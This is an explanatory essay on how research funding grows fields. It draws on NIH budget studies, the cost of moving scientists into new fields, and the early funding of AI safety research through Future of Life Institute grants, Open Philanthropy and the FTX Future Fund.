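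Later research on individual laboratories suggests that extra money mostly buys more work of similar quality. *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output* (2022) finds that laboratories publish more when they receive more funding, but the average citation score of their papers hardly changes. Better-funded laboratories also had better top papers, but their top papers were already better before the money arrived, so the funding probably did not cause the difference.

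Sampat (2024) wrote *Doubling Down* in reply to a proposal to double NIH's budget again, and judged the results of the first doubling "mixed, at best". Academic medical centres grew, and they hired many young researchers on "soft money", meaning salaries that depend on winning grants. NIH was under pressure to spend each year's budget within the year. When growth stopped, more scientists were competing for limited grants and jobs, and people began to worry about the rigour of the research.

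Sampat thinks the boom and bust harmed innovation, but he calls this an instinct and relies partly on Freeman and Van Reenen, so his view does not independently confirm theirs. He also argues that the doubling did little about older complaints that NIH's reviewers were too conservative and biased against newcomers, and that it may have made these problems worse. This criticism would apply even if the budget had grown slowly. He supports a larger budget, but wants it to grow steadily and to include money for testing different ways of choosing projects, possibly with randomised trials.

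Universities contributed heavily to the problem by using soft money to expand. The Whitaker Foundation had told them years ahead when its grants would end. NIH could not give the same warning because it did not know what Congress would do.

### What a grant adds for one researcher

To estimate what the last few grants in a budget achieved, economists have compared scientists who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed it, since national totals cannot show this. Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, studied applications for R01 grants between 1980 and 2000. NIH generally funds applications in order of their review scores until the money runs out. Applicants just above the cutoff should be about as able as those just below it, so if the winners publish more afterwards, the grant is the likely cause.

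Jacob and Lefgren found that a grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of about 7 per cent. According to Freeman and Van Reenen, who cite an earlier version of the study, the effect was larger for younger scientists.

Many scientists who narrowly missed a grant probably found money elsewhere or won an NIH grant later, and kept publishing. Jacob and Lefgren therefore measured how much one grant changes the output of a competitive scientist who has other options, not how many papers $1.7 million of research produces.

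The benefit to the whole field could be much larger. Suppose NIH rejects a scientist, who then wins a grant from a medical charity that would otherwise have gone to someone else. If NIH had funded the first scientist, the charity would have funded the second, whose papers would also be a result of the NIH grant. A comparison of winners and losers at NIH would not count those papers.

The result also depends on the number of other funders. In a field where one foundation provides most of the money, a rejected applicant may have to give up the project, so a grant should make more difference than an R01 did. The grants to young biomedical engineers in the 1990s may be an example, since the recipients thought NIH would have rejected them.

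### Projects that only the stimulus could fund

In February 2009 Congress passed a stimulus package to fight the recession. It gave NIH $10.4 billion to spend within two years, on top of a normal budget of $25 to $30 billion a year. NIH used some of it for new competitions and some for additions to existing grants. It also spent $1.73 billion on proposals that reviewers had already judged good but that NIH had been unable to afford. By lowering the funding cutoff, it could fund about 4,500 of these within two years.

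Park, Lee and Kim (2015), in *Project selection in NIH*, used this decision to compare 2,790 marginal projects, funded by the stimulus, with 9,866 ordinary ones that NIH had funded from its regular budget under the same calls for proposals. The applicants had submitted their proposals without knowing about the stimulus, so they could not have designed them to attract the money.

For each project they took the most-cited paper and divided its citations by the project's cost. The stimulus projects scored 13.8 per cent lower than the regular ones. They were no more likely to produce no publications, but they were 2.2 percentage points less likely to produce a paper among the top 5 per cent by citations. About 7 per cent of the regular projects with publications had such a paper, so the stimulus projects were roughly a third less likely to have one. If a few exceptional papers account for most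 of the value of research, the 13.8 per cent difference may understate the loss.

Including the stimulus projects would have lowered NIH's average only slightly. If every project cost the same and the regular projects scored 100, the stimulus projects would score about 86 and all projects together about 97. A funder who looked only at the average would see a drop of about 3 per cent and miss that the added projects scored about 14 per cent lower than the regular ones.

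Park and colleagues did not have the reviewers' scores, so they compared the stimulus projects with all the regular ones, including the very best, instead of only those just above the cutoff. Their figures therefore exaggerate how suddenly quality fell at the cutoff. Many stimulus projects also started later and had less time to publish, but the gap was at least as large when they compared only projects that began between May and September 2009. It almost disappeared when they controlled for the team's size, earlier grants and similar characteristics, which suggests that the stimulus projects did worse partly because they had smaller teams.

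Park and colleagues also suggest that NIH may have preferred small teams with room to hire, because the purpose of the stimulus was to create jobs quickly. The extra money did not favour newcomers, since a project with an experienced investigator was, other things being equal, 4.5 percentage points more likely to have received stimulus money instead of a regular grant.

Other comparisons suggest that quality falls slowly as NIH funds lower-ranked applications. *Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment* (2015) examined 6,873 heart research grants and found only a modest association between reviewers' rankings and the number of highly cited papers. Gowder summarises a study of NIH's small-business grants in which 19 awards from the stimulus did about as well as 479 from the regular budget, though 19 awards are too few to rule out a substantial difference.

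Park and colleagues measured how good the extra projects were. Unlike Jacob and Lefgren, they had no comparison group of similar proposals that received no money, so they could not tell how much of the work would have happened anyway. A funder needs to know both, because an extra project may be almost as good as the others and still be a poor use of money if another funder would have paid for it.

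The quality of the stimulus projects also reflects the state of the field in 2009. Only 17.3 per cent of new proposals succeeded in 2009 and 2010, so NIH was rejecting many that it considered good. The doubling had helped create this surplus because it paid to train people whom later budgets could not support. Researchers were no longer scarce, so extra money could be used quickly. A young field may have no such backlog of good proposals, as NIH found in the first years of AIDS research.

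### The return to public research as a whole

Estimates of the overall return to research are much more encouraging than the history of the doubling. Clancy, in *Frequently Asked Questions About US Government Funding for R&D*, explains a simple calculation by the economists Jones and Summers. Suppose that a country spends a share s of its income each year on research and on putting new ideas to use, and that this spending produces all of its growth per person, g. One year's spending makes the country richer by g in every later year. At an interest rate of r, that permanent gain is worth g/r today, so the benefit per dollar is:

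g / (s × r)

Clancy uses American growth of 1.8 per cent, spending of 6.5 per cent and an interest rate of 5 per cent, which gives about $5.50 in benefits for each dollar spent. He would roughly double this to include better health and other benefits that national income leaves out. The calculation assumes that research and the investment needed to apply it produce all growth, and it averages over all research, private and public.

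Clancy suggests that the marginal dollar of government research returns between $2 and $5. One study he cites found that an extra dollar from NIH led to $2 to $3 in sales of new drugs. He also uses Park and colleagues' comparison, which he reads as showing that marginal projects were 7 to 43 per cent worse than ordinary ones, depending on the measure. Reducing the average return of $5.50 by those percentages gives $3.14 to $5.12.

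Fieldhouse and Mertens also estimated the return on the federal research spending they studied. As Clancy explains in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, they had to exclude budget changes made in response to the economy. If Congress raises research spending in a recession, for example, a later recovery might look like an effect of the research. Spending on the space race was more useful to them because rivalry with the Soviet Union prompted it.

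*The Returns to Government R&D* estimates that a 1 per cent increase in the stock of knowledge from public research outside defence raises business output by about 0.06 per cent. On average, that stock has been worth about 3.9 per cent of national income. Dividing 0.06 by 0.039 gives roughly 1.5, so an extra dollar of the stock adds about $1.50 to output each year until the knowledge becomes obsolete. The full range of estimates is $1.40 to $2.10 a year, or a return of 140 to 210 per cent. An earlier version of the paper gave 150 to 300 per cent, so the estimate is still sensitive to method. The effect on productivity became clear only after 8 to 15 years.

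A July 2026 working paper by the Congressional Budget Office, as described by the blog Conversable Economist, also estimated a positive return. It considered an extra $30 billion a year of federal research spending for ten years. Over thirty years, each dollar would add $3.57 to national income if the government borrowed the money, and $3.82 if it raised taxes or cut other spending.

Given these estimates, the doubling was probably worth its cost, despite the damage to careers. If biomedical research returns several dollars for each dollar spent, NIH could have wasted a third of the increase and still done more good than harm. Freeman and Van Reenen object that the same money would probably have achieved more if spent over a longer period.

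A high average return is much weaker evidence about a sudden increase in one small field. Fieldhouse and Mertens combine many agencies and decades, and most of the extra spending they study outside defence went to NASA, followed by NIH. Both could draw on large numbers of engineers and scientists. If a small field received an extra $30 million and wasted all of it, the loss would be about one five-thousandth of the $160 billion that the federal government spent on research in 2022, which is too small for any national estimate to detect.

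The size of the increase matters too. The Congressional Budget Office's $30 billion is less than a fifth of federal research spending, and the doubling raised NIH's real budget by two thirds. Clancy says there is no good evidence on how very large increases or cuts in funding affect returns, and he doubts that the United States could increase its research spending tenfold and still earn a good return. A small field's funding can grow tenfold within a few years, as it did in AIDS research between 1985 and 1990.

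## What it costs to move scientists into a new field

A small field whose budget grows tenfold in a few years has to take most of its experienced researchers from other subjects, because it cannot train enough of its own in time. Two large statistical studies are a better guide to what this costs than the physicists and chemists who entered biology in the 1930s, because the Depression had left many of those scientists short of money. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates how much funding it takes to make American biomedical researchers change what they work on. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin, Stein and colleagues, 2025) measures how much less impact scientists' papers have when the scientists move away from their earlier work.

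### Estimating the price from NIH's calls

Most applicants to NIH propose their own projects in open competitions. NIH also issues calls for applications on set topics, each with its own money. A scientist can therefore continue familiar work and enter an open competition, or move towards the topic of a call and compete for its money.

If changing direction cost nothing, scientists would enter whichever competition had the larger expected award, meaning the size of the award multiplied by the chance of winning it. New rivals would keep arriving until the two were equal. So if the calls go on offering more, the difference should equal the extra cost of entering them. With c for the cost of entering and E(w) for the expected award:

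c(call) − c(open) = E(w in call) − E(w in open)

The price of distance is the extra money that the calls offer in expectation, divided by the extra distance that their applicants move, both compared with open competitions. If the calls offered an extra $100,000 a year in expectation and their applicants moved a tenth of a unit further, the price of moving one unit would be $1 million a year.

To measure distance, Myers used an algorithm that the US National Library of Medicine developed to find related articles. It compares the objectives of a scientist's new application with the scientist's previous publications:

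similarity of a and b = sum over all topics of (topic's weight in a × topic's weight in b)

A topic gets more weight the more often it appears in a document and the rarer it is in the literature as a whole, so two documents that both discuss dengue virus at length score much higher than two that both mention cells.

The online appendix to Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* shows how small a difference of one standard deviation is in practice. Its example starts with a trial of Zika vaccines in rhesus monkeys. A trial of a dengue vaccine in the same species would be one standard deviation closer to that work than the average next project. An average next project would be a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV, also in rhesus monkeys. By the paper's estimate, a scientist would need four times the expected funding to be as willing to do the average project as the closer one. A 2018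 version of the paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the price at an extra $1 million a year.

Myers also examined which scientists answered the calls, using about 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call. Only about one pairing in 1,800 led to an application. Depending on the version of the model, a one standard deviation increase in similarity raised the chance of applying by three to nine times as much as an equivalent increase in the money on offer. The lower figures come from versions that allow for competition. More money attracts more rivals, which puts some scientists off, so a model that ignores rivals underestimates scientists' interest in money.

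Whether the estimated price is too high or too low depends on why NIH chose those topics. Staff told Myers that they used calls to fill gaps in what NIH was funding. If scientists had avoided these subjects because they found them unpromising, rather than just unfamiliar, the estimate is too high. But Congress also influences the topics, often after lobbying by disease charities, and this lobbying tends to favour diseases where the scientific opportunities are good. That would make the estimate too low. Congress's influence is limited, however, because NIH usually includes its requests in broader calls. When Congress asked for work on Zika after the 2016 outbreak, NIH included a Zika vaccine in a call that covered many other dangerous pathogens.

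### What fifty scientists would cost

Suppose that a funder wants 50 established biomedical scientists to change direction. The NIH awards in Myers's data averaged about $400,000 in their first year, including overheads. If each scientist needs four times as much to move one standard deviation, the annual costs are these:

| Change of direction | Grant per scientist | Cost of 50 scientists |
|---|---|---|
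| None | $0.4 million | $20 million |
| One standard deviation | $1.6 million | $80 million |
| Two, if each quadruples the price | $6.4 million | $320 million |

The extra cost of a one-unit move is $60 million a year, close to the $50 million implied by the 2018 figure. Over the life of the grants, it would be almost $290 million, nearly five times the first-year cost. The bottom row goes well beyond what the data can support, but it shows why a funder should not expect to buy large changes of direction this way. The Whitaker Foundation's research grants to young biomedical engineers cost roughly $200,000 each in total, so $60 million would have paid for about 300 of them.

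The $80 million would pay for staff, equipment and experiments, so it is not simply a bonus for moving, and the funder would have 50 very large laboratories working on its subject. Part of the money covers the cost of changing direction, since a single piece of laboratory equipment routinely costs more than $100,000. But a laboratory with four times the money is unlikely to produce four times as much.

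A funder can spend less by choosing scientists whose work is already close to the new subject. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top 1 per cent for similarity to a call affected a scientist's chance of applying about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile. NIH had this advantage with AIDS because the cancer virus programme had already produced scientists who understood retroviruses.

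A funder can also offer guaranteed grants. A scientist with a one-in-four chance of a $400,000 grant has expected funding of $100,000, so guaranteeing the grant quadruples that. If so, 50 guaranteed grants costing $20 million in all might be enough for a one-unit move. This is speculative, because Myers's data come from competitions. A scientist who already has secure funding would also gain much less from the guarantee. Still, the estimate suggests that approaching chosen scientists directly, as Weaver did, may be much cheaper than announcing a competition.

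### Who moves, and for how long

Applicants who answered NIH's calls were less likely to be new investigators than those in open competitions (about 20 per cent against 26 per cent), and reviewers gave their proposals slightly worse scores. But Myers concluded that targeted grants may be good value despite the high cost of switching, because more productive scientists pursue them. In a simple comparison, winning a targeted grant raised the average standing of the journals a scientist published in by 16 per cent, against 8 per cent for an open grant. With the fullest controls, both effects were about 7 per cent, so the calls seem to have attracted different people and projects rather than made the same people do better work.

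In *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), Myers and Tham surveyed American academics about hypothetical grants and found that a grant's terms affected who would apply more than how recipients would work. Longer grants made researchers more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. A long grant may therefore do little to persuade researchers with insecure jobs to take up an unfamiliar subject.

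Scientists who apply for a grant in a new field may move into it whether or not they win. Mancuso and Broström (2023), in *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, studied 21 calls that the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research issued between 2011 and 2018. They compared the text of each call with the later publications of winners, rejected applicants and similar scientists who had not applied. Applicants moved towards the topic more than non-applicants did, but winners moved no more than rejected applicants.

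Rejected applicants may have kept ideas and collaborators they gained while writing their proposals, or they may have been moving towards the topic anyway. If writing the proposals redirected them, a call can redirect many more scientists than it funds, although few would apply without a real chance of winning. If they were already moving towards the topic, the call attracted them without changing their direction. Either way, the winners' money probably paid for more research on the topic, but it did not make them change direction more than the rejected applicants did.

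Evidence from clean energy points the other way. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* compared American grantees with matched scientists and found that the grantees' work moved closer to the topic of their grants. The effect was largest at ARPA-E, a government agency for energy technology that tries to attract scientists from outside the field. This suggests that recruitment can work when it is an explicit aim. But the Swedish comparison with rejected applicants is a harder test, because those applicants had also shown that they wanted to work on the topic.

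The changes may also be temporary. Mancuso and Broström note that in Myers's data, winners of NIH's targeted grants at first published work close to the call but drifted away from it after a few years. The news outlet Science|Business reported that a study of Swiss and Norwegian grants also concluded that targeted calls do not change what scientists study in the longer term. A funder who wants scientists to stay will probably have to keep paying them or, like the Whitaker Foundation, create permanent posts.

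### The pivot penalty

Hill and colleagues studied nearly 26 million scientific papers published between 1970 and 2020, as well as American patents. For each paper, they looked at the journals in its reference list and compared them with the journals that the same author had cited in recent work. A paper that draws on the same journals in the same proportions has a pivot of 0. One that draws on entirely different journals has a pivot of 1. In terms of the cosine similarity between the two lists, a standard measure of overlap, the formula is:

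pivot = 1 − cosine similarity

Suppose a scientist's earlier papers cited journals A and B equally. If the new paper also cites them equally, its pivot is 0. If it cites B and C equally, the pivot is 0.5, and if it cites only C and D, the pivot is 1.

The researchers counted a paper as a hit if it was among the 5 per cent most cited in its field and year. About 7.4 per cent of recent papers with the smallest pivots were hits, compared with about 2.2 per cent of those with the largest. The hit rate fell steadily as pivots grew in nearly every field of science, and the decline had become steeper over five decades. Patents showed a similar pattern. Preprints were also less likely to reach a journal if they were far from the author's earlier work.

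If the 50 scientists in the example above each wrote four papers, their 200 papers would include about 15 highly cited ones if they stayed very close to their old subjects and about 4 if they moved as far as possible. On these figures alone, the move would be worthwhile only if a highly cited paper in the new field was worth more than three times as much as one in the old field. It may well be, since a funder usually wants to build up a field because it thinks the work there is unusually valuable.

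### Scientists who turned to COVID-19

Scientists who change direction may be the ones whose work is going badly, in which case their papers might have had little impact whatever they studied. Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist, which controls for lasting differences in ability, but a scientist might still change direction during a period when their work is going badly.

The pandemic provided a better test of the penalty for changing fields. In 2020 researchers from almost every part of science turned to COVID-19, mostly because the world needed the work and not because their own subjects had failed. They moved unusually far from their earlier research. COVID-19 papers were more likely than other papers to have a high impact, as expected with so many people reading and writing about the disease. But the further a COVID-19 paper was from its author's earlier work, the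 lower its impact tended to be. For scientists who had moved a long way, this penalty cancelled much of the advantage of working on such a popular subject.

Hill and colleagues also studied scientists who had built on papers that journals later retracted. The retractions gave these scientists a reason to leave a line of work through no fault of their own. They moved further from their earlier work than similar scientists did, and their papers had less impact.

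These tests make it much more likely that moving itself reduces impact, but they do not show how large the effect would be for people a funder recruits. Scientists still chose whether to work on COVID-19, and many did so in a hurry, without funding or help from specialists. A funder who gives people two years to learn a subject should get better results, but scientists who move only for the money may do worse than those who moved because of an emergency.

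### Citations in a field that barely exists

The study measures impact mainly by citations, which may undervalue early work in a young field. If only 100 people work on a subject, a paper can be important to all of them and still have few citations. Comparing papers within the same field and year helps only if the new field has its own category. Otherwise its papers are compared with those of a much larger neighbouring field.

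An anonymous reviewer, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised the data but noted that papers far from an author's old subject might earn their rewards later. The reviewer added that journals' preferences may have changed over the years, which could explain why the penalty has grown. The reviewer also questioned measuring distance by journal instead of by field, and thought the study had neglected the benefits of pivoting. A scientist who brings a new method into a field may write a modest first paper but improve other researchers' later papers, and the penalty would not include that gain.

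The penalty probably falls as a scientist spends longer in the new field. Hill and colleagues compared each paper with the author's recent work, so somebody who has spent several years in the field no longer counts as having moved. The 2.2 per cent figure therefore describes recent arrivals, and a funder can't assume it holds for the rest of their careers. It also doesn't show how many of them eventually catch up with scientists who started in the field.

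The penalty appeared across different kinds of collaboration, though working in a team does not necessarily mean being taught by an expert in the new subject. Papers with large pivots made less use of well-established combinations of sources, which suggests that newcomers lacked background knowledge that an insider could supply. Pairing each newcomer with an experienced researcher therefore seems sensible, though the field may have very few of them to spare.

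### Relabelling

A scientist who does not want to change fields can instead describe the same work in new words. Nanotechnology, the study and manipulation of matter on the scale of billionths of a metre, is the best-known example. President Clinton announced plans for the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000, and by 2003 Congress had set aside $2.4 billion for it. Eric Drexler, who had made the word famous in the 1980s, complained in *nano a gigantic label* (2003) that scientists were relabelling work they had been doing for decades. In Slate (2016), an insider recalls a colleague who called the word "a 14-letter fast-track to funding", and describes chemists, physicists and materials scientists who became nanotechnologists almost overnight, at least in public. Relabelling had become less common by 2013, according to Physics Today's *US nano thrust tilts toward technology transfer*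 (2013).

The share of the growth that came from relabelling is much harder to estimate. In *Measuring the development of a common scientific lexicon in nanotechnology*, Arora, Youtie and colleagues (2013) tracked the spread of terms beginning with "nano" in scientific writing. They thought the growth of a shared vocabulary had a real scientific basis, but could not fully separate this from scientists' response to policy and fashion. Drexler was not neutral either, since he had his own view of what nanotechnology should be and much of the money was going to other kinds of work.

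The clearest numbers come from the opposite situation, in which scientists had reason to avoid certain words. A study in The BMJ, described by BMJ Group, measured how often the abstracts of newly awarded NIH grants used language related to diversity. The researchers drew up a list of politically sensitive words from reports by the New York Times and the free speech organisation PEN America. Use of diversity-related language fell by 25 per cent between January 2024 and June 2025.

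Some of that fall may reflect real changes in what scientists proposed or in what NIH agreed to fund. But scientists do sometimes change only the wording. Trent Ford, a climate researcher at the University of Illinois, told Government Executive (2026) that proposals that were obviously about the effects of climate change got through without trouble as long as they avoided the phrase. Scientists can presumably also add a few words to make their work appear to be about a subject it isn't.

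Relabelling also affects estimates of what it costs to move scientists. Myers used the topics in scientists' applications to measure how far they had moved, so an applicant who adopted a call's vocabulary without changing the work would seem to have moved. If many did this, the true cost of changing direction is higher than the estimate. Hill and colleagues used reference lists, which are harder to disguise because a scientist doing the same work still needs most of the same sources. A funder could use both measures on its own grantees. If their abstracts have moved into the new field but their references still come from the old one, they have probably just relabelled their existing work.

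## AI safety from 2015 to 2023: first grants and the FTX Future Fund

AI safety had so few researchers in 2015 that its first funders mostly had to pay people from other subjects to enter it. That January, the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on large-scale risks from new technologies, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico. Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and it invited researchers to compete for about $6 million of this.

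### The 2015 grant round

Tegmark reported in *AI grant results* (2015) that about 300 applications sought a total of about $100 million. Reviewers invited roughly the strongest quarter to write full proposals by 17 May. On 1 July the institute announced 37 winning teams, which would share about $7 million over three years (Tegmark, *And the winners are…*, 2015). About one applicant in eight succeeded, and the average award was roughly $190,000.

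The $7 million included $1,186,000 from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that the foundation's staff read first-round applications with Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers, and concluded that $6 million would leave promising projects unfunded. They attended the panel's final meeting in June and added enough to fund all the proposals the panel considered strongest.

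By that panel's standard, the field's absorptive capacity in 2015 was about $7 million over three years, although applicants had asked for fourteen times as much. The true figure was probably higher. Applicants had only a few months to prepare, and the institute told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds, and the winners included little work on deep learning, the technique behind most later progress in AI. Musk's donation also came with a condition that the institute spend $2 million in each of three years, which made short projects hard to fund.

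Open Philanthropy thought the applications were strong overall, but it found significantly fewer very strong ones than the institute's poll of reviewers had suggested. It also expected that some winners could have found money elsewhere. It paid anyway, partly because rejection might discourage talented newcomers from working on AI safety.

The winning projects included work on teaching AI systems human preferences, managing AI's economic effects, and keeping weapons under human control. The definition was broad enough that an economist or a computer scientist could win a grant without moving far from earlier work. Open Philanthropy welcomed the variety because nobody yet knew which lines of research would matter.

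### Larger grants and the first doctoral fellowships

Open Philanthropy soon moved from adding money to another funder's grant competition to funding institutions. In 2016 it gave about $5.5 million to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, under Stuart Russell, who had also led one of the 2015 projects. In 2017 it promised $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, and in 2019 it gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. The OpenAI grant is the hardest of the three to judge as safety spending, because OpenAI became a leading developer of the systems that safety researchers worry about.

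In 2018 the foundation also began to support doctoral students, starting with seven AI fellows. A doctorate takes about five years, so the fellowships could add few independent researchers before 2023. By contrast, the foundation could decide within months to spend another $30 million.

### Was the field short of money or people?

80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) treated the 2015 round as evidence of a shortage of people, although the round's organisers saw it as a success. 80,000 Hours gives career advice to people in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with money and careers. Its co-founder Benjamin Todd pointed out that Open Philanthropy had needed only about $1 million to fund the remaining good proposals. He knew of other wealthy donors, including billionaires, who wanted to pay for AI safety research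 but thought there were too few capable researchers.

Todd defined a field as short of a particular talent if one more paid worker with that talent would achieve much more than a donation equal to the worker's salary. He argued that AI safety skills took years to acquire and few people were interested, so "even raising salaries won't help significantly". In other words, he thought supply elasticity was low.

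Three years later his organisation partly retreated from that position. 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'* explained in November 2018 that fields lacked people with specific skills, and that a generally talented person might be no use to them. AI safety needed machine learning researchers who could open up new lines of work, people who could run small research organisations, policy researchers who could make sense of a new subject, and officials who understood it. Some posts that would have been hard to fill two years earlier had attracted so many good applicants that employers could not tell the best ones apart.

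Employers also hesitated to raise pay because they might have to give existing staff the same rise. By the article's estimate, if an organisation with ten equally paid staff raises all salaries by 10 per cent to attract one more person, its payroll grows by about two of the old salaries.

Open Philanthropy's hiring in 2018 showed that good applicants were easier to find than staff who could assess and train them. The foundation made recruiting research analysts, who would work across all its causes, a priority for the whole year. Muehlhauser reported in *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* that more than a hundred applicants had very strong CVs and seemed to share the foundation's aims. Twelve people came for three-month trials, and the foundation hired five applicants in all, one without a trial. Staff usually could not tell who was suitable until about two months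 into the trial. They also lacked training materials and examples of finished work, because much of the work was new to them too. Muehlhauser concluded that the pool of talent was strong but that the foundation's "current ability to assess and deploy" it was weak.

Rejected applicants began to doubt that there was a shortage. In *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, posted in early 2019, a pseudonymous applicant described 20 applications in twelve months, which took seven or eight weeks of full-time work and led to no offers. The applicant had ranked about 16th among 6,000 German medical students and had eight publications. To the applicant, the movement's message sometimes felt like "when we said that we need people, we meant capable people", though the applicant acknowledged that nobody had said this.

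Most of the 20 positions were in operations, biosecurity, grantmaking or general research, so the post is weak evidence about the demand for AI safety researchers. Its author also knew several other highly qualified people who had failed at least five times. Another applicant replied that about 100 hours of applications in 2018 had led to offers from three fixed-term programmes, including a research position at Oxford.

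### The argument about vetting

*EA is vetting-constrained*, posted anonymously on 9 March 2019, offered a third explanation. It argued that the movement had money, surplus applicants and at least 10 to 20 new organisations that could employ them, but too few grantmakers to evaluate the organisations' proposals. One new project had approached four funders. Three deferred to the fourth, which postponed its decision from November to December, then until after the holidays, and still had not replied. The post recommended expanding vetting capacity and then funding more organisations.

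Grantmakers only partly agreed. The manager of a fund for movement-building projects had received fewer applications than expected and could have spent more time on each. The fund had supported perhaps a quarter of its applicants, and about half were clearly below its standard. A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy wrote that the bottleneck "isn't in vetting precisely". The foundation had already made many of the easy grants, and the remaining projects often needed help with the idea, the plan or the team before they were ready for funding. A third respondent wrote that senior experts were the bottleneck, because grantmakers had to consult them about unfamiliar subjects and they were busy with their own research.

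These accounts are compatible if experienced people were scarce but beginners were not. A new organisation needs a leader before it can hire juniors, and a funder needs someone who knows enough to judge that leader. Paying more beginners to apply would have done little to solve either problem. NIH had the same trouble in the 1980s, when money for AIDS research grew faster than the staff who managed it. But the evidence from 2019 is mostly anecdotal, and much of it concerns effective altruism as a whole.

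Hiring more grantmakers would not have been enough if they needed years of experience. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), Open Philanthropy increased its grants for all causes from about $30 million a year in 2014 and 2015 to between $200 million and $300 million by 2017. It then held its spending steady for several years to evaluate its work and build its staff.

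### Todd's estimates in 2021

In July 2021 Todd estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruism. The movement was spending about $420 million a year, just under 1 per cent of that sum. Two groups of donors accounted for 85 per cent of the committed money: Moskovitz and Tuna, with $22.5 billion, and the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange founded after 2015, with $16.5 billion.

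Todd called his figures "extremely rough" and used a simple model to show how money could outgrow people. He assumed that donors could spend 2 per cent of their wealth each year without running it down. On the other side, they would employ 30 per cent of the movement's active members at $100,000 each:

yearly surplus = 0.02 × committed funds − 0.3 × members × $100,000

| | Committed funds | Members | Yearly surplus |
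|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $10 billion | 2,500 | $125 million |
| 2021 | $50 billion | 7,500 | $775 million |

The membership had tripled while the surplus had grown sixfold. Todd thought the surplus was concentrated in work on long-term risks such as AI, and was much less obvious in global health. He noted that donors had taken longer to spend money on AI safety because, unlike biosecurity, it had no existing profession that could use the money.

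He thought the most valuable people were those who could plan large projects, run them or evaluate grants. In his personal judgement, gaining one more person well suited to such a role was usually better than gaining a donor who gave $3 million a year, and often better than gaining one who gave $10 million. For junior posts, he estimated that there were about 240 vacancies a year and perhaps 1,000 early-career members who wanted them, which fits the rejected applicants' experience.

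In a conference talk that October, *The growth of effective altruism*, Todd (2021) urged the movement to be more ambitious. In July he had warned that FTX's value could easily fall by 80 per cent, and that its founders could not sell many of their shares without driving down the price.

### The FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's chief executive, was the main funder of the Future Fund, which opened on 28 February 2022. The fund's *Announcing the Future Fund* named a team of four under Nick Beckstead, who had worked on grants at Open Philanthropy. The team wanted to find ways to spend large sums on humanity's long-term prospects and planned to test new methods in 2022.

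By late June the FTX Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. At that pace, its spending over a year would have nearly matched Todd's estimate for the whole movement. The figures below are rounded, so the parts don't add up exactly.

| Method | Awards | Total | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open call | 69 | $26 million | $380,000 |
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | $185,000 |
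| Chosen by staff | 25 | $73 million | $2.9 million |
| All | 262 | $132 million | $500,000 |

AI received 76 of the awards but only about $20 million. Biosecurity and the effective altruism movement itself each received more.

The open call ran for three weeks and drew more than 1,700 applications, or over 400 for each member of the team. With help from outside advisers, the team decided on all but roughly 12 per cent within about two weeks. It funded 4 per cent of all applications. The team could quickly reject the many applications that had little to do with the fund's aims, and it spent much of its time debating borderline cases.

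The team had hoped that technology entrepreneurs and other outsiders would start new projects, but most of the promising applications came from people already in the field or in effective altruism. It received requests for tens or hundreds of millions of dollars from people who had not yet tried their ideas on a small scale. Many applications "seemed relatively shoehorned into our areas of interest", which suggests that some applicants had relabelled other work to fit. One exception was a $1.5 million grant for Lionel Levine of Cornell University's mathematics department to work with his students and collaborators on the theory of AI alignment, or how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

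Three weeks was a very short time to test whether outsiders would enter the field. One reader of the fund's report pointed out that someone with a full-time job and no contacts in the movement would have struggled to work out a good project in that time. Another follower of Bankman-Fried heard about the fund only in April, after the call had closed.

### Regranting

The fund also delegated budgets to independent part-time grantmakers called regrantors. *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* gave the reason: "Large funders aren't always aware of the best opportunities." The program began with about 20 regrantors in February and had more than 100 by April, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars. More than 50 other people could recommend grants but had no budgets. The fund set aside over $100 million for a trial of about six months.

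Regrantors found projects and recommended them to the fund. Staff checked each recommendation mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually approved it within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors for the amount and quality of their grantmaking, based partly on whether it later supported the same projects itself. It gave larger budgets to regrantors whose choices it liked. More than half of all regrantors had made no grants by June, while a few had used up their budgets and received more.

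Sixty of the 168 regrants were for AI, and they totalled $11 million. Almost half of that, $5 million, went to one organisation, Ought, to build a research assistant based on a language model. More than 20 university students received between $3,000 and $20,000 for summer projects, mostly in AI safety. Another grant of up to $490,000 paid for a nine-week course in machine learning and its safety for up to 100 students, or about $4,900 each if every place was filled.

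The FTX Future Fund preferred regranting to its other funding methods. It thought that it would not otherwise have heard of most of the regranted projects, and that they were about as good as those it found in other ways. Regranting also took less than half as much of the fund's staff time per dollar as the open call, although this comparison leaves out the regrantors' hours.

Delegation therefore seems to have eased the shortage of grantmakers that people had complained about in 2019. But regrantors mostly used their own contacts, and the fund published no list of their names. Several readers pointed out that a public list might have flooded regrantors with requests and flattery. Keeping the list private favored people who already knew a regrantor, so the fund also needed something like the open call to reach everyone else.

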